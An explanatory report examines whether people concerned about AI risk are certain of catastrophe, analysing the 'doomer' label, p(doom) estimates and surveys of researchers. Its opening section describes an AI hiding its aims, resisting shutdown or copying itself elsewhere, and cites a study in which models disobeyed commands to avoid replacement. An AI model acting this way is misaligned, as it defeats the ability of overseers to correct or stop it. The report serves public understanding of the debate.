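# Are people who worry about AI risk certain of doom? The "AI doomer" image and the published estimates

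## What people mean by "AI doomer"

"AI doomer" is a label for someone who worries that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size. Most people who use it mean it as a criticism. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' low opinion of AI. The label often suggests a person who is sure that AI will kill everyone. Some people do hold a view close to that. Many others who worry about AI have published estimates of the risk, which help show whether they hold it too.

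### The feared outcomes

The worry is mostly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The worst outcome is human extinction. Another is disempowerment, in which humans permanently lose control over the future but may survive. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, could lead to either. The term existential catastrophe covers extinction and any equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

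The usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe starts from the fact that humans owe their position among other animals to their brains, not their strength. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that a machine much more intelligent than humans could outmanoeuvre them wherever its goals conflicted with theirs, and might hide its aims until nobody could stop it. Such conflicts could arise because developers find it hard to give a system exactly the goals they intend. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once switched off. The change could also come fast. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

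Critics contest each of these steps. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic, argues that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone programs it in. Defenders of the argument reply that the drive follows from having any goal. They can point to a June 2025 study in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that models in some circumstances disobeyed direct commands to prevent their own replacement. This is evidence that the behaviour can appear, but not that a future system would get away with it. A common reply is that someone would just turn the machine off. The blogger Goedecke finds this implausible because an AI able to build a "super-plague" could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to another data centre. A reader can find all of this reasonable and still think the outcome unlikely, because showing that something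 could happen does not establish how probable it is.

### Reading the numbers

People in this debate call their probability of catastrophe their p(doom). The catastrophe, the period and the conditions vary by speaker.

A probability often summarises a frequency, such as the share of past winters in which a river flooded. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, an entry on an explanatory site about AI risk, points out that there are no past human extinctions to count. One could derive a base rate from the extinctions of other species or the causes of mass human death, but the entry advises treating the result with caution. A probability of AI catastrophe is therefore a **degree of belief**, a measure of how strongly a person expects it. Someone who puts 10% on catastrophe expects it about as much as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Two careful people can give different numbers after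 looking at the same evidence.

People can also call themselves optimists while giving a p(doom) well above zero. AISafety.info reports that when an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she said she was an optimist. When the interviewer asked whether that meant 0%, she said it was more like 15%.

A **conditional probability** is the probability of one thing given that another happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 90% chance of catastrophe if they do. If catastrophe can come no other way, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or 45%. This person could truthfully give either 90% or 45% as their estimate, but a reporter who quotes the 90% without the condition makes them seem almost sure of catastrophe, when they think it is slightly less likely than not.

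The choice of summary matters when reporting survey answers. If seven hypothetical respondents answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 97%, the **median**, or middle answer, would be 10%, while the **mean**, the sum divided by seven, would be 25%. The **quartiles** divide the list into quarters. The lower quartile would be 2% and the upper 40%, with the middle half of the answers between them. Without the 97% answer, the mean would fall to 13%, but the median only to 7.5%. A few very high estimates can therefore pull the mean well above what the typical respondent thinks.

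### Several views under one label

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates three views that the label can refer to. The first is that AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent it. Many AI researchers, engineers and policy analysts hold this view, as do heads of AI companies. The second is that extinction is highly probable. The entry names Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and adds that people with this view generally think prevention is worth attempting even though it will probably fail. The third is the fatalistic view that extinction is inevitable, so there is no point in trying to prevent it. "Doomer" often has that meaning in arguments about climate change, but AISafety.info considers such fatalism uncommon among people worried about AI. The site's contributors want to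 reduce the risks of AI, so they have an interest in separating these views, but a person can still hold the first and reject the other two.

People also use "doomer" more loosely. Some apply it to those who predict that AI will put artists out of work, and a few to those with the opposite pessimism, who think AI will never become capable. Outside discussions of AI, a doomer may be anyone gloomy about technology or the future in general. That meaning doesn't fit the many people who worry about AI but are optimistic about most other technology. *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the word for people with pessimistic views about outcomes from AI, a definition that doesn't specify how pessimistic they must be.

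Other writers use the term much more narrowly. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* applies "doomerism" to a particularly extreme subset of those concerned about existential risk, with Yudkowsky among the most outspoken. The article quotes Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studies the AI safety community around San Francisco. Kaplan had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer, although TechTarget acknowledges that people sometimes use the word to describe themselves. He also found that opinions on the likelihood of a hostile AI takeover ranged widely, from highly probable to merely possible.

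Rob Bensinger has proposed replacing the label "AI doomer" with four terms tied to numbers. The terms refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that matches or exceeds humans at most or all intellectual tasks.

| Bensinger's term | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | below 2% |
| AGI-wary | around 2–20% |
| AGI-alarmed | around 20–80% |
| AGI-grim | above 80% |

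The terms have not caught on, but the bands show how wide a range of estimates "AI doomer" covers. A critic may apply it to someone at 5%, who thinks humanity will very probably be fine, and to someone at 95%. Bensinger also has separate words for what people want done about AGI, because a view on whether and when to build it does not follow directly from a probability of extinction.

The image of the doomer who is sure of disaster depends on confusing the view that extinction is plausible enough to act on with the view that it is highly probable or certain. A critic calls someone who holds the first view a doomer, and the audience thinks they hold the second. The word makes this confusion easy because "doom" can mean either ruin or a fate that nobody escapes. In p(doom) it means only ruin, since the number is the probability that the ruin happens.

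A writer can describe people who worry about AI risk as certain of doom without being hostile to them. Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote *machines of ruthless efficiency* between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic. He describes concern about AI as a spectrum. At its far end he places "the existential risk crowd" and writes that they believe in "Capital-D-Doom", in which AI systems will become superhuman at enough tasks to gain control. But someone who gives that outcome a 10% chance is surely worried about existential risk and does not believe that it will happen.

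Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* similarly conflates two documents from 2023. One was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced AI systems. The other was an article by Yudkowsky in TIME magazine, which argued for being willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Techdirt presents the second as an escalation of the first within a few days. But they were different proposals, and a person could want a six-month pause as a precaution while thinking survival likely.

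### The 2023 statement as a test case

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with several hundred signatures. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and of the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

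The statement doesn't show that its signatories are certain of doom, since it contains no probability, date or description of how extinction would come about. Its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also suggests that they aren't certain, because governments prepare for both without believing that either is bound to end humanity. An unlikely risk can still be a high priority when the stakes are large enough. For example, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Signatories do commit themselves to the view that the risk is real and big enough to deserve effort on a scale similar to that for pandemics and nuclear war.

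HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that the organisers kept the statement brief to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. The center's full list of names supports his account. Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Paul Christiano, who then directed the Alignment Research Center, all signed, as did many professors with no public estimate. Published estimates among concerned researchers run from a few percent to above ninety, and a signature doesn't show where in that range a signatory falls.

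The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after its publication he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought it belonged with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he had taken the statement to mean that. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and that he should learn not to sign group statements. Because he partly misread what he signed, his case does not show that the statement is compatible with no extinction risk, but it does show how little can be inferred about a person's beliefs from their signature. Schneier also agreed with three other commentators, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought that most signatories believed runaway AI to be some way off. They were guessing,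 with no poll of the signatories to support the claim.

The headlines that surprised Schneier presented extinction as a possibility, not a certainty. The New York Times wrote of a "Risk of Extinction" and the BBC wrote that AI "could" lead to it. A reader who concluded that the experts expected extinction went beyond both headlines.

A more drastic appeal followed in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the ban was to last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely, along with strong public support. Someone who believed that nobody could ever meet these conditions would have little reason to set them. The wording gives no probability of extinction, so signing this appeal also doesn't show how likely a signatory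 thinks disaster is.

### The claim, stated exactly

This report examines the claim that everyone concerned about AI risk is certain of doom. Concerned researchers are people working on AI or AI policy who think extinction or permanent loss of human control is likely enough to deserve priority now, whatever probability they give. "Doom" means existential catastrophe. "Certain" would strictly mean 100%, which hardly anyone claims about anything, so a fairer test is whether they hold the near-certain position, the view that catastrophe is at least about 90% likely, either unconditionally or if someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

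A single concerned researcher is enough to refute the claim in this form, if they sincerely estimate 20% and go no higher than 90% even assuming that superintelligence arrives. Kaplan's observations already count against it, though an anthropologist's impression of one community is weaker evidence than estimates people have put their names to. Few critics would defend the word "everyone" if pressed, but they might fall back on two weaker versions.

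Only a survey or a broad collection of estimates can test the claim that most people who worry about AI risk are certain of doom. The median is the figure to check, because if more than half of a group answer 90% or higher, the median must be at least 90%. A median far below that rules out the claim for the people who answered. A mean can't rule it out in the same way, because a mean of 50% could come from a group that all say 50% or from one split evenly between 0% and 100%. A fair survey would sample concerned researchers, since AI researchers in general include many who are not worried at all, and they pull the median down. It would also make clear whether the answers assume that superintelligence gets built.

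Checking the claim that "the leaders are" certain of doom requires dated statements from particular people, including any conditions they attached, and a rule for who counts as a leader. The people newspapers quote most often on extinction are not necessarily the most cited scientists or the heads of the largest safety teams. The rule has to be set before anyone looks at the estimates, because a critic who chooses the list afterward can get nearly any result. Even if the claim were true of the leaders on some sensible list, it would not show what other concerned researchers believe.

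## What a "probability of doom" is a probability of

The notation in p(doom) comes from mathematics, where p(rain) would be the probability of rain, and it can make an estimate look more exact than it is. People who exchange p(doom)s may not agree on what doom is or what period they are talking about, whereas a weather forecaster and her audience roughly agree on what rain is and which day the forecast covers. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

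To compare two p(doom)s, a reader needs to know which outcome each speaker has in mind, by when it would happen, and what would have to happen first. The reader also needs to know whether each speaker is reporting a personal impression or has adjusted it for other people's opinions. Newspapers and online lists often leave all of this out.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong by Tim Tyler, a programmer who doubted the danger. The next year he advised anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" not to consult an organisation that wanted their money to save the world. Nobody seems to have found another example before late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a written discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shah may have picked it up from others or come up with it independently.

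The term became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and both Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning about AI. By December the New York Times was calling it Silicon Valley's grim new metric.

Some people assumed that Eliezer Yudkowsky had invented p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, describes its writer's surprise at hearing him complain about it. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had encouraged its use himself with an essay that discussed humanity's chances of success in terms of very long odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute number.

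### Which outcome

Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made ChatGPT possible. In 2023 people misinterpreted a few probabilities he had quoted on a podcast, so he published *My views on "doom"*, which gives a separate figure for each outcome. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down those figures. "Powerful AI" here means AI able to make human labour obsolete.

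| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover, 9% through other causes such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other ways |

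The outcomes overlap, so the three main figures can't be added together. A takeover that kills most people counts towards all three. About half of the takeover probability covers cases in which most people survive at least the first ten years.

Lists of p(doom) estimates put Christiano at "50%". This is roughly the 46% chance he gave of an irreversibly damaged future, but 26 of those 46 percentage points are for futures in which most people are still alive ten years later. He gave only a 20% chance of most people dying, so reading "50%" as the chance that AI kills everyone more than doubles his estimate. Even people who followed his work closely could be unsure which figure was his. One commenter, whose own estimate was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than 50%.

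AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table of published estimates, lists 10% for Christiano in 2019. That figure is his estimate of how much worse the future is *in expectation* because people fail to align AI, meaning that they fail to give it the goals they intend. An expected loss multiplies the size of each loss by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing all the future's value and a 40% chance of losing a quarter of it both give an expected loss of 10%. The 2019 figure also leaves out wars and other disasters that don't come from misaligned AI. Christiano may well have become more worried by 2023, but we can't work out how much more by comparing this 10% with the later "50%".

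People with very different p(doom)s can also give similar odds of extinction by a given date. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told an interviewer in 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A viewer who commented on the interview gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. Their p(doom)s differ by a factor of five because they disagree about the chance of later extinction and of catastrophes that people survive.

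People can also give the same number while expecting different outcomes. The discussion of *Taboo P(doom)* gives the hypothetical example of two people with the same number, one of whom expects AI to take humans apart for their atoms. The other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone might live very well, but humanity loses most of what the future could have held. Measures that would prevent one of these outcomes might do little to prevent the other.

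### By when

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, responded to a colleague's public resignation by writing that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" was over 10%. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) reported his caveat that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence that would arise once AI systems could improve themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the uproar that followed his post. His estimate is clearer than most because it names both the outcome and the period. But it gives no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%, although someone who believed 90% would be unlikely to put it that way.

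Converting a figure for ten years into one for the century requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the risk of extinction were exactly 10% in every decade, the chance of surviving the 7.4 decades to 2100 would be 0.9 to the power 7.4, or about 46%, and the p(doom) for 2100 would be 54%. But many concerned researchers expect the danger to be greatest around the time that superintelligence arrives. If it arrives soon and humanity survives, the figure for 2100 might be only slightly higher than the figure for 2036. If it arrives in 2060, nearly all the risk would come after the decade Hubinger's figure covers.

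A person's p(doom) can depend on the date it covers. In the comments on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), one reader describes people who doubt that current language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) but expect AGI to be hard to align. They could give a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030. King lists uses of the term that cover the next five to ten years and others that cover 80 to 200 years. He adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean the chance that AI *ever* kills everyone.

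Some estimates cover a period with no fixed calendar dates. Christiano's 20% in 2023 covered the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, so it would apply to the 2030s if that happened in 2030 and to the late 2040s and early 2050s if it happened in 2045. His more recent warnings do refer to the calendar. In a series of public lectures, he said that he saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk even within six to twelve months (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as someone who had long believed that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. A large part of what changed is how soon he thinks the danger could come, which a p(doom) given without dates would not show.

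### On what condition

In those lectures Christiano also gave a conditional estimate, that the chance of takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI along the fastest and easiest path. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he does not expect developers to take the very fastest path, though he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures, put the risk at perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions, but a little later spoke of driving it "down from 50%". Someone who heard only the later remark could easily mistake 50% for Christiano's forecast.

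Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much a condition can matter. In the discussion of his post, he compared his 15% estimate for a takeover by systems that humans build with about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid one. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, although he doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent scenario. Critics looking for an alarming number and companies looking for a reassuring one could both find it among these estimates.

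AI Impacts records a similar spread for Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher. In 2019 he gave a 60–70% chance that AI would cause a significant risk of harm without any safety work, 30–40% with a moderate amount, and 10–20% with the best that people could manage. Since expected precautions lower an overall estimate, someone with a low p(doom) may still consider the technology dangerous. A person who says 5% because they are sure governments will intervene may be more afraid of unregulated AI than a person who says 20% and expects no intervention.

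Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made headlines in the autumn of 2026 by estimating a 50% chance that everyone dies if someone creates superintelligence. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language account of a story from Britain's Express, he had settled on a range of 10–90% after years of thought, felt unable to narrow it, and decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. He does not expect his estimate to leave that range before humanity has either survived or not, so he isn't nearly certain of doom even if superintelligence is created.

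The condition makes little difference to Irving's overall estimate, because he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. It would matter much more for someone who accepted his 50% but doubted that anyone would ever build superintelligence.

Lists also give "10–90%" for Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In August 2022 Karnofsky considered what would happen if someone developed transformative AI very soon, in a world much like the present one. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. He was criticising overconfidence in both directions, including near-certainty that AI would take over, so his range, unlike Irving's, isn't really an estimate. Lists that present it as his p(doom) omit both the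 criticism and the scenario it applied to.

Bengio's 20% also factors in the chance that human-level AI arrives soon. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying in July 2023 that he had arrived at "like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a chance of more than 50% that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Even if the second chance were exactly 50%, multiplying the two would give 25%, so at least one other consideration must have lowered the result to 20%. It could have been an 80% chance that such an attack would end in catastrophe, for example, but Bengio's exact calculation isn't public. If the whole 20%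 depends on human-level AI arriving within the decade, his estimate *given* that it arrives is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%, so a colleague who says "40% if we get human-level AI" might hold the same view.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published every step of his calculation in 2021. AI Impacts lists his six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and act strategically (65%).
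- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power against human wishes turn out much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in highly damaging ways (65%).
- This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
- The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%. Leaving out the first two gives about 10%, the probability of catastrophe if such systems are feasible and people have strong reasons to build them. Leaving out the first four gives 38%, the probability once some systems are already seeking power and doing great damage. All three numbers follow from the same beliefs. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and Soares got 77% in 2021 from the same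 six steps. Breaking the question into steps lets two people find where they differ, though it doesn't make them agree.

The post on Yudkowsky's complaint recommends giving at least two numbers, one for doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques and another for doom overall. A commenter objected that developers will use different techniques by the time they reach superintelligence, so the conditional number could greatly exaggerate the danger, and people would still quote it as a forecast. The objection is fair, but two labelled numbers are harder to confuse than one unlabelled number.

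### One's own impression or everyone's

In June 2024 Hinton said that his own impression of the existential risk was above 50%. After taking into account the views of others, he put it at 10–20%. The first figure is his **independent impression**, the probability he reaches from the arguments as he sees them. The second is an **all-things-considered estimate**, which allows for the possibility that people who disagree with him have noticed something he has missed. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes the higher figure and Axios the lower. Both report him correctly, but they give readers very different ideas of how worried he is.

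The gap can be even wider. Someone who cannot think of a realistic way for superintelligence to go well might have an independent impression close to 100%, but a far lower final estimate after considering how often confident predictions about technology have failed.

An all-things-considered estimate better shows what a person would bet on, but independent impressions are more useful for averaging a group's opinions. Suppose nine researchers each put the risk at 10% and a tenth puts it at 60%, for an average of 15%. If the tenth sees the others' answers and drops to 20%, the average falls to 11%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The nine opinions now count twice, once in their own answers and again in the tenth researcher's. Katja Grace, a researcher who founded AI Impacts, tried to avoid this in a 2023 talk, *Will AI end everything?*, by asking her audience to set aside what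 others thought and come up with their own guess. Her own figure of 19% covered only one scenario, in which AI systems with bad goals gain control of the future.

Hinton commented on a third number in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. This does not show that he lowered his estimate from 50% to 10%. Accepting someone else's figure as reasonable is a weaker commitment than offering one's own, and the question had a deadline that his earlier answers lacked.

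### A worked example

The views of Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, show how a "probability of doom" depends on which outcome counts as doom. In 2026, in the comments on a February survey of AI safety leaders, a reader asked him for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He answered that AI *takeover* in that period was about 35% likely. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt thinks that, given a takeover, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation and literal extinction is about 25% likely.

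Shlegeris didn't multiply these numbers himself, but together they imply about a 9% chance (0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875) of a takeover that leads to extinction. From the same estimates, one journalist could report that a leading safety researcher sees a 35% chance of doom within ten years, and another could report that he sees a 9% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

Even the 9% is easy to misread, because the two numbers behind it cover different periods. The 35% is the chance of a takeover in the next ten years. Greenblatt's 25% is the chance that a takeover causes extinction at any time in the 300 years afterwards, excluding cases in which well-informed humans choose to stop existing. So 9% is the chance of a takeover by about 2036 that sooner or later leads to extinction. The chance that a takeover wipes out humanity *by* 2036, which is closer to what the reader asked, must be lower unless extinction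 always follows quickly. A full estimate would also have to include extinction from other causes, though Shlegeris says that takeover is the main reason he expects mass deaths in the next decade.

His older estimates are also hard to compare. AI Impacts lists him at 50% for existential risk from AI in 2020 and at 25% for an AI coup in 2023. These figures and the 35% from 2026 each measure something different, so they can't be read as one estimate that fell and then rose.

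### Whether to stop using the term

King thinks people who want to reduce the risk should stop using the term "p(doom)". His first reason is that it is ambiguous. Two people who argue over their p(doom)s might disagree about whether language models can become generally intelligent, how quickly superintelligence would follow, or how hard it would be to align. If they don't say which, they talk past each other.

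King also thinks the term is unpersuasive. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, and many find the idea of extinction from AI strange too. Hearing both together makes it easy to dismiss the number as invented and the worry along with it. He points out that campaigners convinced the public of the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without centering the discussion on numerical probabilities. He would instead tell a general audience that the technology is risky and unproven. A commenter doubted that this would help, since the obvious reply is that every technology is risky and humanity is still here. Responding to that requires explaining *how* risky AI is, which brings the probabilities back.

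King's remaining complaint is that people now use p(doom) to show which group they belong to. Some give a high number to signal that they are insiders, and those who don't want the risks considered reply with insults such as "doomer". He argues that this makes "doomers" look like a single group, which outsiders can dismiss as soon as one member makes a bad argument. Yudkowsky has a similar objection, comparing the number to an astrological sign. He adds that people with the same p(doom) may have very different ideas of how AI would develop, and that most have no training in estimating probabilities. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has refused to give an interviewer his p(doom), partly because he thinks asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies that they matter more than they do.

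Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. The answer might reveal more about what someone believes, but the question is harder and also ambiguous. Critics asked whose policy he meant and how small the remaining risk would have to be for extinction to count as prevented. Others would still ask for a probability but replace "doom" with a more specific outcome, such as AI takeover.

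Giving up numbers would not remove the ambiguity. "I'm very worried about AI" leaves the outcome, period and condition unstated, just as "my p(doom) is 50%" does, and people also disagree about what probability "very worried" implies. King's defenders can answer that nobody mistakes such a remark for a measurement, but a stated number lets critics ask more specific questions. When Christiano puts takeover at 22% and most people dying at 20%, a critic can ask how much the two overlap and what would have to change for either to fall. Someone who thinks all such numbers are guesses can still ask whether a person's guesses are consistent.

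## How far apart the estimates of concerned researchers lie

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked the people who would attend for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The summit is a small meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine respondents let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95% with a median of 25%.

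Few surveys come as close to sampling concerned researchers and nobody else. The much larger ones cover AI researchers in general.

### People who work on the risk

The mean answer at the summit was 34.1%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and answers in the twenties were the most common. Nine of the 59 respondents (15%) answered 70% or more. In Bensinger's proposed vocabulary, the middle half ranges from "AGI-wary" to "AGI-alarmed".

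These answers show that not everyone concerned about AI risk is certain of doom. They also suggest that most are not, because 50 of the 59 respondents gave less than 70%, and near-certainty begins at about 90%. The highest answer was 95%, so between one and nine respondents think catastrophe by 2100 is nearly certain.

The organisers attached no condition to the question, so a modest answer could also come from someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives but doubts that it will arrive this century. The respondents' forecasts of AI progress make that combination unlikely. The organisers also asked by what year AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, defining it as AI able to automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy, and every answer fell between 2027 and 2045. A person who gives AGI even odds by 2045 needs a particular reason to think that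 superintelligence probably won't follow by 2100.

Some respondents may think that building superintelligence with today's methods is nearly certain to end in disaster, yet give a modest overall figure because they expect governments to ban it or developers to abandon those methods first. The survey is therefore good evidence about who expects catastrophe overall, but weaker evidence about who expects it if superintelligence is built with today's methods.

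Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the tendency was weak. The correlation between the two answers was −0.25, where −1 would mean that the risk fell in a perfectly straight line as the date moved later. Squaring it gives about 0.06, so differences over timing account for only roughly 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

Part of the spread in estimates comes from the word "disempowerment". One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's existed. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

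In 2021, Bensinger ran an earlier poll of people working on long-term risks from AI. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noted that its estimates were notably higher than those from three previous anonymous surveys on roughly similar questions, the oldest from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The commenter was considering whether people state lower probabilities in public than they privately believe. If that were the main influence, all four anonymous surveys should have produced high estimates, but only Bensinger's did. The difference more likely comes from who was surveyed, since the earlier surveys did not all draw on people who worked on AI risk professionally.

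### AI researchers in general

AI Impacts ran a far larger survey in October 2023, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people replied. To see how much the wording mattered, they gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

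| Cause of the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

Respondents who considered only loss of control (the middle row of the table) gave higher answers than those asked about catastrophe from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, and with groups this large, a gap of 3.2 points between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Perhaps the mention of lost control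 brought a vivid scenario to mind. Many respondents evidently are not firmly committed to their numbers, and a difference of a few points between two surveys means little if the wording also differs.

Respondents also considered what would happen in the long run if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean 9%. This question is useful because, like the conditional version of the near-certain position, it assumes that very advanced AI arrives.

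The published figures imply that at most about 4% of the surveyed researchers could have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 90% or higher. About 58% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and 10% gave it at least 25%. If everyone had given the lowest answer consistent with those shares, 10% of respondents would have answered 25%, another 28% would have answered 10%, a further 20% would have answered 5%, and the rest would have answered zero, for a mean of 6.3%. Each 1% of respondents who moved from 25% to 90% would raise the mean by 0.65 percentage points, so about 4% could move before it reached the actual mean of 9%. The share could be that high only if everyone else answered as low as possible.

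Most pessimists in the survey were not certain of a bad outcome. Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Just over two-thirds of all respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, reports that the researchers sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. The general version of the extinction question, shown in the table's first row, had a mean answer of 18.3% and a median of 10%. All three versions together had 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2%. 51% of those answers were 10% or higher, and 26% were 25% or higher. A Czech account,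 Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a matching mean and a median of 10% for the same 1,489 people.

The median for the general question doubled between the two surveys, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. A headline saying that researchers now think extinction twice as likely would exaggerate a small shift. The method used for the 2023 answers shows that at most about 14% of the 1,489 here could have answered 90% or more. This ceiling is higher mainly because the mean is higher.

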